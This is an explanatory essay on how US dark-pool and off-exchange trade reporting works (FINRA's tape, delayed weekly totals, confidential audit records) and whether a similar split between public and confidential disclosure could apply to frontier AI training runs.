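# Off-Exchange Trade Reporting as a Model for Disclosing Frontier AI Training Runs

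## What dark pools and AI developers keep secret, and why

A dark pool is a private venue for trading shares where outsiders cannot see the orders waiting to trade. In the United States, the responsible firm must report each trade once it happens, and the trade appears on a public record within seconds, without the pool's name. Weekly totals that name the pool come out weeks later. This arrangement lets large investors keep their plans private while still giving everyone else a fairly complete account of what traded and at what price.

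The companies that build the most capable AI systems also train them privately, over weeks or months, and outsiders often learn of a model only when it is released. Governments have started to ask for reports on the largest training runs, but developers say they have reasons to disclose little, mostly competition and safety. The rules for reporting off-exchange trades already strike a compromise between similar interests in disclosure and secrecy, and some of it might carry over to AI.

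### Exchanges, dark pools and the tape

US law treats a stock exchange, such as the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq, as a marketplace that brings together buyers and sellers of securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, looks at whether the marketplace takes orders from multiple buyers and sellers and matches them by fixed rules that leave the operator no discretion. An exchange registers with the SEC, files its rules publicly and publishes the best prices at which its users currently offer to buy or sell each stock.

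An alternative trading system (ATS) matches orders much as an exchange does, but under lighter regulation. Its operator registers as a broker and joins the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) describes dark pools as ATSs that keep their best-priced orders out of the public stream of quotations. In 2010, a handful of other ATSs did publish quotes there. According to the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), a proposal to repeal some order-routing rules, no ATS for listed shares now does so, though some show quotes to their own subscribers or sell them through data vendors.

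An off-exchange trade is a share trade made anywhere other than a registered exchange. In January 2026, by the SEC's count, 17 exchanges and 33 alternative trading systems (ATSs) were handling listed US shares, and off-exchange trades made up 49.9% of the volume. Dark pools, which are a type of ATS, account for only part of that off-exchange volume. *Liquidity Landscape (US edition)* (2026), published by Liquidnet, which runs an ATS, puts ATSs at 14% of US volume and other off-exchange trading at 34%. Much of the 34% comes from wholesalers, dealers who fill small investors' orders from their own shares.

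Trades from all these venues go onto the consolidated tape, the public stream of trades in US-listed shares. A companion stream carries quotations, the prices at which someone is willing to trade. The SEC calls the quotations "pre-trade transparency" and the trades "post-trade transparency". A dark pool stays out of the quotation stream, but its trades must appear on the tape.

### Why a large investor hides an order

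Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 1,000,000 shares of a company trading at $50. Other traders notice, and the price rises by 0.2%, to $50.10, before the fund has bought anything. The order now costs the fund $100,000 more. This kind of loss, in which the price moves against a trader after others detect a large order, is called market impact. The 0.2% is illustrative, and the real figure depends on the stock and on how quickly the fund trades.

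Others can detect the order because it rarely trades in one piece. The SEC's *Regulation of Non-Public Trading Interest* (2009) put the average trade on the public markets at under 300 shares. At 250 shares a time, the fund in the example would need 4,000 trades. Brokers still split a large "parent" order into many "child" orders and spread them across venues. FINRA's *Can You Swim in a Dark Pool?*, a guide for ordinary investors, describes someone selling 500,000 shares on an exchange in a series of smaller trades, with the price falling as other traders realize there is a large seller. Professionals who watch the market all day are best placed to profit, because they can buy early in a short rise and sell before it reverses.

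How much the leak costs depends on how much of the order is left. If the fund already holds half its shares, the same ten-cent rise costs it $50,000. If the price rises after the last share is bought, the fund loses nothing on the purchase. An investor who has finished buying can therefore usually accept a public report of the trade. An investor who has bought 250,000 shares and still wants 750,000 is worse off, because a report of the first purchases suggests that more buying may follow.

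The SEC faced this problem in 2009, when it proposed to name the ATS on each public trade report in real time so that investors could see where shares were trading. Reports of exchange trades already named the exchange. The proposal left out trades worth $200,000 or more because the SEC worried that if a report named a pool known for very large trades, other traders might guess that the same buyer would be back for more. At the time, public reports identified ATS trades only as off-exchange. The Congressional Research Service's *Dark Pools in Equity Trading* (2014) describes the same practice.

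Traders hid orders long before dark pools existed. On the old trading floors, brokers fed a client's large order into the market in pieces and told nobody the total. SEC rules let customers keep an order off public display. Exchanges offer hidden orders too. At the median exchange, the share of stock volume that traded against them rose from 16.0% in early 2015 to 30.7% in the second quarter of 2025, according to the SEC.

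This secrecy has a downside for everyone else. Dark pools take their prices largely from the exchanges, but their own waiting orders don't contribute to those prices. If enough trading moves to dark pools, public prices may stop reflecting what people want to buy and sell, a concern FINRA acknowledges in its guide. Reporting trades afterward solves only part of this problem, because orders that are never filled don't appear in the public record of trades.

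### Training runs and how to measure them

A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Most of this computation has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large amount of data. Shorter stages, such as fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples, then adapt the model to particular uses.

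The usual measure of a training run's size is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A large run takes 10^26 or more. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed.

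A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, such as reporting the run or testing the model for dangerous abilities. A frontier developer is a company that trains models above a high threshold, though each law sets its own. Lawmakers like computation as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts and because, very roughly, more of it makes a more capable model. The article treats training computation as a way to choose which models to examine more closely, and warns that it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

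Training compute is also a less exact measure than it sounds. The article finds no agreed standard for counting it. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and fine-tuning, while the EU's AI Act counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Two developers could therefore do identical work, report it honestly and publish different numbers. Share trades don't have this problem, because the number of shares and the price are the same whoever reports them.

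### What the record of a run could give away

Much of what developers want to protect falls under trade secret law. In the United States, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not generally know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue someone who steals the information, but not a rival who works it out independently, and permanently loses the protection by publishing the secret.

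A complete record of a training run would include several kinds of facts, some more sensitive than others. The last column below is a judgment about how a competitor would use each kind.

| Fact in the record | What it would tell a rival | How useful, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| The run exists | Someone is training, or has trained, a very large model | Slight for an established developer, whose rivals assume as much; more for a newcomer |
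| Start and end dates | When a new model might reach the market | Considerable until release, then little |
| Size in FLOP | Roughly how capable the model is and what it cost | Considerable until release; less once rivals can test the model themselves |
| Hardware | Type and number of chips, perhaps the supplier and site | Moderate, for as long as the developer keeps using the same equipment |
| Data | Sources, proportions, filtering | High and long-lasting, because a rival can copy it |
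| Method | The model's design, its training settings and the order of its training stages | Highest, for the same reason |

The dates and size are somewhat like an investor's order. They are sensitive before release, when a rival who knew them could bring forward a launch or cut prices, but they lose most of their value once the model goes on sale. The data and method stay valuable for longer. Much of the raw data may come from public sources, but the developer's own selection and cleaning remain useful to a competitor long after release.

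Research that the article cites estimates that every nine months, better algorithms contribute as much as doubling the training budget would. On that estimate, a rival nine months behind that obtained the leader's methods would gain about as much as it would from doubling its spending on computation. The methods are worth even more if progress has sped up since then. Publishing them would not be safe even after a delay of a few months, so any public record that developers could accept would probably have to leave out data and methods entirely.

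The harmless-looking entries are harder to judge, because rivals can sometimes use them to work out what was left out of the published table. The size of a run is approximately the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. If a run of 10^26 FLOP lasted 116 days, or about 10^7 seconds, the whole system must have averaged 10^19 FLOP per second. A rival who estimates that each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second can work out that the developer used about 25,000 chips. That is a decent estimate of hardware the record never mentioned, though if the guess about each chip is wrong by a factor of two, the chip count will be too. Size can also hint at the amount of data and the number of parameters, since researchers have worked out which proportions of the three give the best results for a given budget.

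### The comparison, stated exactly

Dark pools hide the intention to trade. Contrary to the popular picture, completed trades appear on the public tape almost at once, with the price, the number of shares and a mark showing that the trade happened off-exchange. Only the figures that name the venue are both delayed and aggregated. Under FINRA's *Trading Otherwise than on an Exchange*, the rule that governs publication, these figures are weekly totals of shares and trades in each stock for each alternative trading system (ATS), published at least two or four weeks after the week in question, depending on the stock.

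FINRA compiles the named totals from individual trade reports, as its *OTC (ATS & Non-ATS) Transparency* explains, and the tape draws on the same reports. Firms attach an identifying code to each report, so the regulator knows from the start which firm reported the trade, but the tape omits the code. Neither publication includes the investor's identity or the size of the parent order.

If AI disclosure followed this model, a developer would keep its plans private. Soon after a training run above some threshold ended, a public entry would record the run without naming the developer. Figures published under the developer's name would follow later, as totals or in broad ranges. A regulator would hold the full details confidentially throughout.

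The analogy is imperfect in at least two ways. A share trade takes an instant, so "before" and "after" are easy to tell apart, whereas a training run takes months. The developer may then spend months more on fine-tuning and testing before anyone can buy the product. A report on the day the run ends might therefore be more like a report on the fund's first 250,000 shares than on its last.

The other difference is whom the reports name. The weekly totals name a pool but not the many customers who trade in it. A developer trains models for itself, so a report that named it would identify the party with the secret, which the trading rules never do. The closest equivalent to a pool in AI may be the cloud company that rents out the chips, at least when the developer does not own them.

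It is unclear whether this kind of split could work for training runs, and nobody appears to have published a proposal based on this exact comparison.

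## How US off-exchange trades reach the public record

An invented trade shows how the reporting rules work. Suppose the pension fund from the earlier example has started buying its 1,000,000 shares, and the company is in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. At 10:15:30 a.m. on Tuesday, March 3, 2026, a dark pool matches the fund's broker with another broker whose client is selling. They trade 40,000 shares at $50 each, or $2,000,000 in total. The fund still needs 960,000 shares.

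| Record | Earliest date | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape | March 3, within about 10 seconds | Stock, price, number of shares, time, off-exchange mark | Pool, brokers, investors |
| Weekly total | March 23 | The pool's name, with its shares and trades in this stock | Individual trades and prices |
| Monthly block figures | April 30 | The pool's large trades across all stocks | Which stocks they were |
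| Regulators' records | Never public | Both brokers and the orders behind the trade | |

### From the match to the tape

Only one firm should report the trade, or the record would count the shares twice. FINRA's *6380B. Transaction Reporting*, the rule for reports made through a facility run by the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), requires the "executing party" to report, meaning the firm that receives an order and executes it without sending it elsewhere. Here that is the broker that runs the pool. It reports 40,000 shares, not 80,000, even though one client bought 40,000 and another sold 40,000. The fund files nothing. A companion rule, 6380A, sets the same deadlines for Nasdaq's facilities.

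Some trades, such as those two brokers agree on by telephone, have no obvious executing party. The seller's broker reports these trades, unless the two brokers agree that the buyer's broker will and the seller's broker records that agreement at the time.

The reporting period starts once the two sides have agreed on all the essential terms, including the actual price and the number of shares, according to FINRA's *Trade Reporting Frequently Asked Questions*. The operator must then report the trade as soon as practicable and no later than 10 seconds after it takes place. If the operator's system records time in milliseconds, FINRA measures lateness in milliseconds, so a trade made at 10:15:30.000 must be reported by 10:15:40.000, and a report even one millisecond after that is late.

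Firms' systems must start reporting a trade immediately, and the rule specifically forbids programming them to wait until the last of the 10 seconds allowed. The National Law Review explains that a firm also may not release the trade to other market participants before it sends the report to FINRA.

A trade reported late still goes on the record, marked as late. But under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 13-19*, it cannot count as the "last sale", the most recent price for the stock. Repeated late reporting without a good reason can also breach FINRA's general standards of conduct. FINRA makes some allowance for the very few trades that someone has to enter by hand.

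Brokers report off-exchange trades to a trade reporting facility. They can choose among three, two run by Nasdaq and one by NYSE, all as facilities of FINRA. The chosen facility passes each report to a securities information processor, a central system that combines trades from every venue and publishes them (FINRA, 2026). This public record, called the tape, has three streams, one for stocks listed on NYSE, one for those on Nasdaq and one for those on other exchanges.

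### What the tape gives away

The operator reports the stock's symbol, the number of shares, the price without commission and the time. It also reports whether the trade was a purchase, a sale or a "cross" between two clients, and includes a code that identifies the order.

The tape shows less. Anyone watching can see that 40,000 shares changed hands off-exchange at $50, when the trade happened, and whether it was reported through NYSE's facility or one of Nasdaq's. The choice of facility reveals little about the pool, since any broker can use either. The tape also doesn't show whether the buyer or the seller was more eager to trade. Traders often guess by comparing the price with the best public bid and offer, but this doesn't help with trades halfway between the two, where many dark pools trade.

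The fund is still somewhat exposed, because a trade of 40,000 shares stands out. Other traders now know that a large buyer and a large seller traded, but not whether either has more shares to buy or sell. Leaving out the pool's name makes that harder to guess, but the price and size are public from the start.

Firms have little control over how much detail reaches the public record. FINRA forbids them from combining separate trades at the same price into one report. If the pool had filled the fund's order in 160 pieces of 250 shares, the operator would have had to report 160 trades. FINRA does any adding up later.

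Some trade reports must also include a code, called a modifier, so that readers don't mistake the price for the current market price. A broker needs one if, for example, it agrees at 10:15 to trade at the price from 10:00, or at an average of the day's prices. When the price comes from an earlier moment, the report usually gives both times. If a broker cancels a trade during the same day's regular trading hours, it must also report the cancellation within 10 seconds.

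Some transfers don't appear on the public tape because their prices would mislead people. For example, if an owner sells shares at a token price as a gift, the broker reports the sale so that FINRA can assess a regulatory fee, but the public doesn't see it. An AI register would need notes on how each developer counted its FLOP.

### When the pool's name appears

Under *6110. Trading Otherwise than on an Exchange*, FINRA must wait at least two weeks after the trading week ends before publishing a pool's weekly totals for "Tier 1" securities. These are stocks in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, a broader index of large companies, plus certain exchange-traded products. For other listed stocks, FINRA must wait at least four weeks.

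The week of the fund's trade ended on Friday, March 6. FINRA has said it publishes the figures on Mondays. On that schedule, the total would come out on March 23, 20 days after the trade. For a smaller company's stock, it would come out on April 6, 34 days after the trade.

Suppose the pool handled 600 trades in the stock that week, for 310,000 shares. Its entry would list those two numbers next to its name. A reader could work out that the average trade was about 517 shares, but not that a single trade made up 13% of the total. The entry would not include the dates or prices of the trades.

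In a quieter pool, the weekly total could reveal much more. If the fund's trade was the pool's only one in the stock that week, the entry would read "40,000 shares, 1 trade". Anyone who had saved the tape could search it for off-exchange trades of 40,000 shares. If there was only one, they would know the pool, the price and the time. FINRA sets no minimum number of trades for an ATS's weekly entry, so in a case like this the fund's main protection is the delay before the entry is published.

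Even then, the reader would have identified only the pool, not the fund trading in it. An AI developer that finished only one very large training run in a reporting period would not have that anonymity.

FINRA also publishes monthly figures of its choosing on each ATS's block trades. SEC rules define a block as at least 10,000 shares or at least $200,000 worth of stock, and the fund's trade qualifies on both counts. The figures for March could appear on April 30 at the earliest, 58 days after the trade. They combine all stocks, so they show how much block trading a pool does but not which stocks it involves. They are therefore less detailed than the weekly totals for large companies, and they appear after a longer delay.

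### Dealers outside the pools

FINRA also publishes weekly totals, with the same delays, for wholesalers and other firms that trade outside the ATSs, but it doesn't always name these firms. If a firm averages fewer than 200 trades a day in a stock, FINRA combines its figures for that stock with those of other firms below that threshold.

Suppose three dealers trade a stock during a five-day week:

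| Dealer | Trades in the week | Average per day | How FINRA publishes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15,000 | 3,000 | Under the firm's name |
| B | 750 | 150 | In an unnamed total of 1,200 |
| C | 450 | 90 | In the same unnamed total |

FINRA applies the test separately to each stock, so it might name dealer B in one stock but not in another. The test counts trades and ignores their size. FINRA would not name a dealer that bought 500,000 shares in a single trade, but it would name one that bought the same number in 5,000 trades of 100 shares, an average of 1,000 trades a day.

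This suits firms that trade rarely, whose individual trades would be easiest to identify. It works less well if few firms fall below the threshold, because the rule sets no minimum size for the unnamed group. If dealer B were the only firm in it, the "combined" figure would be dealer B's alone, and people who knew the market might well guess whose it was.

Even for small dealers, FINRA publishes each firm's total across all listed stocks and its block trades, at least a month after each month ends. A firm's overall trading can therefore be public while its trading in a particular stock appears without its name. The ATS rule doesn't protect small volumes in this way. A pool already has some cover because it handles customers' trades, whereas a dealer often trades for itself.

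### What only the regulators see

The pool's operator also has to tell FINRA which brokers it acted for. It can do this by reporting the cross for the tape and filing two more reports, one naming the fund's broker and one naming the seller's. FINRA calls the two additional reports "non-tape" because it never publishes them.

The order code in the original report connects the trade to the consolidated audit trail, a database of what happens to orders in US stocks and options from the moment a broker receives them. Firms record when they send an order to another venue, change it, cancel it or fill it. The SEC and the self-regulators, but not competitors or the public, can use these records to trace the 40,000 shares back to the fund's much larger order and then look for its other trades.

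The confidential file therefore contains much more than the public entry with names added. The tape records a finished trade, while the audit trail also covers orders that never led to one. A regulator needs both to determine whether someone traded ahead of the fund. The closest equivalent for AI would be a confidential record that also included training runs a developer started and abandoned.

### How the delays came about

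In 2009 the SEC proposed a much simpler system, which would have named each ATS on the tape in real time. The number of active dark pools had grown from about 10 in 2002 to about 29. Together they handled 7.2% of share volume in the second quarter of 2009, and none had more than 1.3%. The SEC argued that brokers who could see which pools were trading which stocks would find it easier to fill their clients' orders.

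At $50 a share, the exception for trades worth $200,000 or more would have begun at 4,000 shares and covered the fund's 40,000-share trade. But the exception applied to each trade, not to the whole order. If the broker had bought the shares in 160 trades worth $12,500 each, the pool's name would have appeared on the tape 160 times.

This was a serious gap because, by the SEC's figures, pools that mostly matched smaller orders handled more than 90% of dark pool volume, and those orders could be pieces of much larger ones. The exception would have helped investors who traded in blocks but offered little to those who traded the same amount in small pieces.

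The SEC asked for comments on alternatives to naming the ATS for each trade in real time. One was to publish each ATS's volume at the end of the day, and another was to name the venues of large trades then. The SEC did not adopt real-time naming.

In March 2010, FINRA began letting brokers that ran dark pools ask the reporting facilities to publish each pool's total volume every day. Participating brokers had to use a separate identifying code for the pool's trades. No broker had joined by September 2013, when FINRA proposed a compulsory rule.

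That result is discouraging for voluntary disclosure, though it is hard to know why firms didn't join. A pool that joined alone would have needed the separate code and would have revealed its volume while its rivals kept theirs private. It could also always publish its own figures in any form it liked.

Besides informing the public, the compulsory rule, Rule 4552, was meant to help FINRA identify ATSs that had reached a trading threshold. Under SEC rules, an ATS takes on extra duties, which may include displaying its best prices publicly, once it handles 5% of the trading in a stock for at least four of the previous six months. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2013) explains why FINRA could not identify these ATSs from existing reports. ATSs reported their volume to the SEC quarterly without breaking it down by stock.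 Trade reports did cover each stock, but a broker could use the same code for its ATS and for the rest of its business.

Compute thresholds could have the same problem. If a legal duty applies to each training run above 10^26 FLOP, a developer's total computation for the year won't show whether the duty applies.

Rule 4552 required each ATS to send FINRA weekly totals of its own trades in every stock. FINRA used feedback from firms and its own committees to propose publishing the totals after two or four weeks. It said these delays were long enough to prevent leaks about sensitive trading, particularly in stocks that trade less often.

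Ten organizations commented, and eight of them broadly supported the aim, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc; Notice of Filing* (2014), the order that approved the rule. One of the eight, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents brokers and banks, asked that ATSs report monthly instead of weekly. So did IEX, which then ran an ATS, and the Securities Traders Association. Monthly totals would have better concealed investors' trading, but the three groups presented the change as a way to match an existing SEC reporting rule. FINRA kept the weekly schedule.

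Others thought the rule too narrow. NYSE, which competes with dark pools, pointed out that ATSs handled about 14% of volume while other off-exchange venues handled over 22%. The fund manager Fidelity also wanted the rule to cover the rest of the off-exchange market. FINRA answered that ATSs were a suitable first step.

FINRA repeated its claim that the delays were long enough to avoid damaging leaks. The Securities Traders Association wanted a formal review after a year, with another round of public comment, but FINRA declined and said it would review the delays from time to time. The two- and four-week periods therefore began as a judgment by FINRA and the firms it consulted. Those firms knew how large orders work, but they had an interest in keeping the delays long.

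Whether a two-week delay is long enough depends on how fast an investor trades. At 40,000 shares a day, the pension fund would need 25 trading days to buy its 1,000,000 shares. It would still need 440,000 when the totals for its first week came out on March 23. With the four-week delay for smaller stocks, it would need only 80,000 more when the totals came out. A fast enough buyer would finish before either date.

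The slow buyer is probably safe too, as long as the pool is busy. Readers can't tell from a weekly total of 310,000 shares that one investor accounts for part of it. The risk is to a slow buyer in a quiet pool, where the figures come out too early and cover too few trades.

### From self-reporting to FINRA's own totals

FINRA published the first totals under Rule 4552 on June 2, 2014, covering the week of May 12. The ATSs had calculated these totals, and FINRA warned readers that it had not checked them. From February 2015, every ATS also had to use its own code on trade reports, so FINRA could add up the reports itself and compare the results with the ATSs' totals.

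FINRA's *Proposed Rule Change Relating to Alternative Trading System Volume and Trading Information* (2016) reports that in most weeks, more than 75% of alternative trading systems (ATSs) had sent totals that exactly matched their trade reports. Excluding three ATSs that calculated or reported their trades differently, the two sets of figures agreed 99.99% of the time when measured by volume. When they disagreed, the mistake was nearly always in the ATS's own total. Some ATSs had included cancelled trades, and others had counted the same volume twice.

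Since February 2016, FINRA has calculated the weekly totals from trade reports instead of requiring ATSs to report them separately. An ATS that is exempt from trade reporting must instead post its volume on a public website. The change reduced the work for most ATSs and made the figures more accurate. It also prevented firms from reporting one number for the tape and a different one for the totals.

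Both sets of figures came from the ATSs, so the comparison was good at catching arithmetic mistakes but could not catch a trade that an ATS had left out of both sets. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it compared a developer's summary with that developer's own detailed filing.

FINRA expanded the public record in stages. During 2016 it added monthly block figures for ATSs and weekly totals for other off-exchange firms. A change that took effect in December 2019 added block figures for those other firms too. Throughout, FINRA left the names of venues and dealers off the tape.

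### Half the market, almost around the clock

Off-exchange trades made up 50.1% of US share volume in July 2026, according to *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026) by Cboe, which runs several exchanges. That was roughly 8.7 billion shares a day. Off-exchange trades made up 50.61% of volume in 2025, the first full year in which they exceeded half, according to *US Securities Volumes* by Rosenblatt, a broker that tracks trading venues.

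Rosenblatt's *Let There Be Light* puts dark pools at 17.74% of US volume in 2025. Its definition of a dark pool is broader than FINRA's definition of an ATS because it includes platforms on which a single dealer trades with its customers. Trades like the fund's have become unusual. Rosenblatt found that blocks made up a record low of 3.32% of volume in ATSs used by institutions in the last quarter of 2025. Most trades that reach the tape from these venues are small, so a 40,000-share entry is more noticeable.

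The biggest change to the record in 2026 affected trades made outside normal hours. Until March 30, the reporting facilities opened at 8 a.m. Eastern Time, and a broker had until 8:15 to report a trade made at 5 a.m. Since then, the facilities have opened at 4 a.m., and the 10-second limit has applied to 5 a.m. trades too. A broker that traded at 11 p.m. on a Tuesday still had until 4:15 the next morning to report the trade.

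New hours that took effect on December 6 closed most of that gap. The facilities now run from 9 p.m. on Sunday to 8 p.m. on Friday, except on holidays and during a one-hour break each evening from Monday to Thursday. The 11 p.m. trade must now be reported within 10 seconds, while one made during the break, at 8:30 p.m., can wait until 9:15. The major exchanges planned to begin overnight trading the same evening, mostly to serve investors overseas, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Some off-exchange venues were already open at night, and before the new hours, the public often learned of their overnight trades hours later.

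The SEC's proposal to repeal the trade-through rule would have a smaller effect on the record. That rule generally stops a venue from filling an order at a worse price than another venue is publicly offering. A broker that relies on an exception to the rule must add a modifier to its trade report. Without the rule, the modifier would have no purpose. The tape would still show the price, size and time of each trade, but readers would lose one explanation for an unusual price.

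Critics of the consolidated audit trail, the confidential part of the system, have long objected to its cost and to the amount of customer information it holds in one database. In February 2025 the SEC excused brokers from supplying the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers. Further cuts to the database would leave the public tape unchanged, but they could make it harder for regulators to connect a trade with the order and the investor behind it.

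## What theory says about delay, aggregation and small numbers of reporters

FINRA first set its two- and four-week delays by judgment, but economists have modeled the underlying problem since the 1980s. Their models show how a trade reveals what the trader knows, and how traders change their behavior when they know the trade will be reported. The models were built for financial markets, so applying their results to training runs requires some care.

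### How a trade gives away a secret

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, models a market with three kinds of traders. One insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, regardless of its value. Market makers see only the sum of everyone's orders, and competition forces them to set the price at their best estimate of the share's value given that sum.

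The simplest version has one round of trading. The share's true value v has expected value p₀ and standard deviation σ_v, and the noise traders' orders have standard deviation σ_u. In equilibrium, the insider buys (σ_u/σ_v) × (v − p₀) shares, and each extra share of net buying raises the price by σ_v/(2σ_u).

Suppose people expect the share to be worth $50, give or take $2, and noise traders' net orders typically come to 10,000 shares either way. An insider who knows the true value is $52 buys 10,000 shares. On average, that raises the price to $51, for an expected profit of $10,000. Buying 12,000 shares would raise it to $51.20 and reduce the expected profit to $9,600. So the insider stops at 10,000 shares, and on average the price moves only halfway to $52.

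With more rounds of trading, the insider spreads the buying out. In the limit of continuous trading, the insider's private information enters the price at a steady rate, and the price fully reflects it by the end.

If the noise traders' orders doubled, the insider could buy 20,000 shares at the same average price and earn twice as much. In general, a secret is safer when there is more similar activity around it. Training runs above 10^26 FLOP are hard to conceal in this way because there are few of them.

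Unlike Kyle's insider, the pension fund may know nothing special about the company, but its orders still move the price because market makers can't tell the two apart. Training runs have no equivalent of the market maker, who turns every clue into one public price. Rivals have to collect hints about chip orders or electricity use for themselves, and they will reach different conclusions.

### When the trader must report afterwards

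*Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) extends Kyle's model by requiring the insider to publish each trade after it happens and before the next round begins.

The insider adds a random number of shares to each trade so that the report does not reveal the share's exact value. The paper calls this dissimulation. Without it, the insider in the example would buy 5,000 shares for every dollar of hidden value, and everyone could infer from a report of 10,000 shares that the share is worth $52. But if the market trusted reports completely, the insider could sell 10,000 shares in the first round, let everyone conclude that the value was $48, and then buy an unlimited number at $48, because market makers who felt certain of the value would not raise the price however large the order. An outcome in which the market fully trusts the reports therefore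 cannot be stable.

The amount of blurring is large. *Mandatory Disclosure in Oligopolistic Market Making* (Kim and Choi, 2026) restates the model with explicit formulas. When market makers compete fully, the random part makes up (N − n)/(N − n + 1) of the variance of the insider's trade in round n of N. With ten rounds, that share is 90% in the first round and half in the ninth. The last round has no random part because the insider has no later trades to protect.

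Disclosure still halves both the insider's expected profit and the price impact of an order, compared with continuous trading and no reports. With the numbers above, the insider would expect to earn $10,000, the same as from a single round of trading, instead of $20,000. The market also learns the insider's secret sooner, even though each report is a poor guide to it.

Kim and Choi also find that disclosure does more good when there are few market makers. With three, it cuts price impact by 57% instead of 50%. The few firms in their model set prices, and someone else files the reports, so this finding doesn't support disclosure in AI merely because AI has few competitors.

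A developer would probably not copy the insider's method, because random share trades cost little, while a decoy training run would use up scarce chips for weeks. It would be much easier to change what goes into the report, for example by splitting one run into two or choosing a favorable way to count FLOP. Reports in the model are always accurate, so the insider cannot do either. The model therefore includes the motive to mislead but not the method a developer would likely use.

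*Confidential Treatment Requests* (Lew and Teo, 2012) models delayed disclosure that requires a regulator's permission. In the United States, investment managers with more than $100 million in assets must publish their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter, but they can ask the SEC to keep a position confidential for longer, usually up to a year. The request must describe the investment plan. In the model, the manager gives the SEC an estimate of the share's value, and both the trade and any later trades made while the position is confidential must be consistent with that estimate. If the SEC refuses the request, the trade becomes public and the market can infer the estimate from it.

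The manager therefore adds noise to the estimate itself. If the SEC always refused, the noise would have the same variance as the share's value. By the paper's formula, the noise variance falls to about 17% of that level when the chance of approval is 50%, and approaches zero as approval becomes certain. This is the most useful result here for anyone designing a confidential file, because a developer that suspects the regulator may one day publish the file has a reason to make it less precise from the start. The regulator then gets less accurate information even if it never publishes anything.

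### Dealers caught in the middle

In practice, the report often poses the greatest risk to someone other than the party with the secret. *Trade disclosure regulation in markets with negotiated trades* (Naik, Neuberger and Viswanathan, 1999) considers a dealer who buys a large block from an investor and must then sell it to other dealers. The question is whether the public should learn about the first trade before the second takes place.

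Faster publication can leave an investor who sells a block of shares better or worse off. Once the trade is published, other dealers no longer have to worry that the first dealer knows something they don't, so they take the shares more readily, and the first dealer can offer the investor a better price. But if the investor's trade hints at bad news about the company, publication lowers the share price while the first dealer still holds the block, and the dealer will charge the investor for that risk.

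A cloud company that has promised a developer more chips than it has would be in a similar position, because an early report could raise the price of the chips it still needs. A developer that trains on its own chips has no such middleman, and little in the model applies to it.

Later work on dealer markets is also divided. *Who Sees the Trades?* (Garratt, Lee and colleagues, 2020) finds that publishing trades can make dealers more willing to trade with each other, because their customers' orders then give them less of an information advantage over competitors. Limited disclosure, however, makes dealers warier of each other and can reduce trading. *What type of transparency in OTC markets?* (Vairo and Dworczak, 2023) compares reports after a trade with rules that let customers request quotes from several dealers before it. It finds that reports are better than secrecy and quotes are better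 still, but that adding reports to a market that already has quotes brings no benefit and can do harm.

That last result is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the post-trade half of the system because it seems like the moderate choice. But the result assumes that customers shop around for a price, and nobody shops around for a training run in that way.

### Dark pools and the accuracy of prices

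Zhu (2014), in *Do Dark Pools Harm Price Discovery?*, argues that under natural conditions dark pools make public prices more accurate. FINRA's guide for investors raises the worry that they make prices less accurate.

In his model, a share is worth either a fixed amount more than people expect or the same amount less, and its true value soon becomes public. Some traders pay to learn the value early. Others simply need to buy or sell, and waiting costs them money. The exchange fills every order but charges a spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices. The dark pool is cheaper because it matches orders at the midpoint of those prices, but it can fill an order only if someone wants the other side of the trade.

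Suppose the pool has 100 ordinary buyers, 100 ordinary sellers and 50 informed traders who know the share is worth more. All 50 want to buy, so 150 buyers compete for 100 sellers, and each buyer has a 67% chance of trading. Ordinary traders are equally likely to be on the crowded side or the less crowded side, so their average chance is 83%. Informed traders are always on the crowded side, so they lean toward the exchange while ordinary traders lean toward the pool. Orders on the exchange therefore reveal more about the share's true value. In one of Zhu's numerical examples, adding a dark pool cuts the typical pricing error from 7.1% of the possible price move to 2.6%. However, the spread on the exchange usually widens.

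In Zhu's model, the benefit shrinks when private information stays private for longer, and in rare cases a burst of ordinary orders misleads the market more than it would have without the pool. The model also assumes that each informed trader is too small to move the price alone. Ye and a different Zhu (2018) study a single large informed trader in *Strategic Informed Trading and Dark Pools*, and find that prices become less informative as the trader's private information becomes more valuable. A frontier developer looks more like this large trader than like one of many small ones.

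The sorting of traders has no obvious counterpart in AI, because developers don't choose between a pool and an exchange, but a smaller result in Zhu's paper is more relevant. If the pool publishes its total volume right after trading, without names or any indication of who wanted to buy, market makers have three numbers: purchases on the exchange, sales on the exchange and volume in the pool. They also have three unknowns, which are the share's value, ordinary buying and ordinary selling. Zhu proves that they can almost always solve for all three. An anonymous total that is harmless by itself can therefore reveal the share's value when combined with figures people already had.

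The proof requires market makers to know how many informed traders there are and exactly how they behave. An AI developer's competitors would have only rough estimates, but they could still do the same kind of subtraction and get a rough answer.

### Why companies don't volunteer the information

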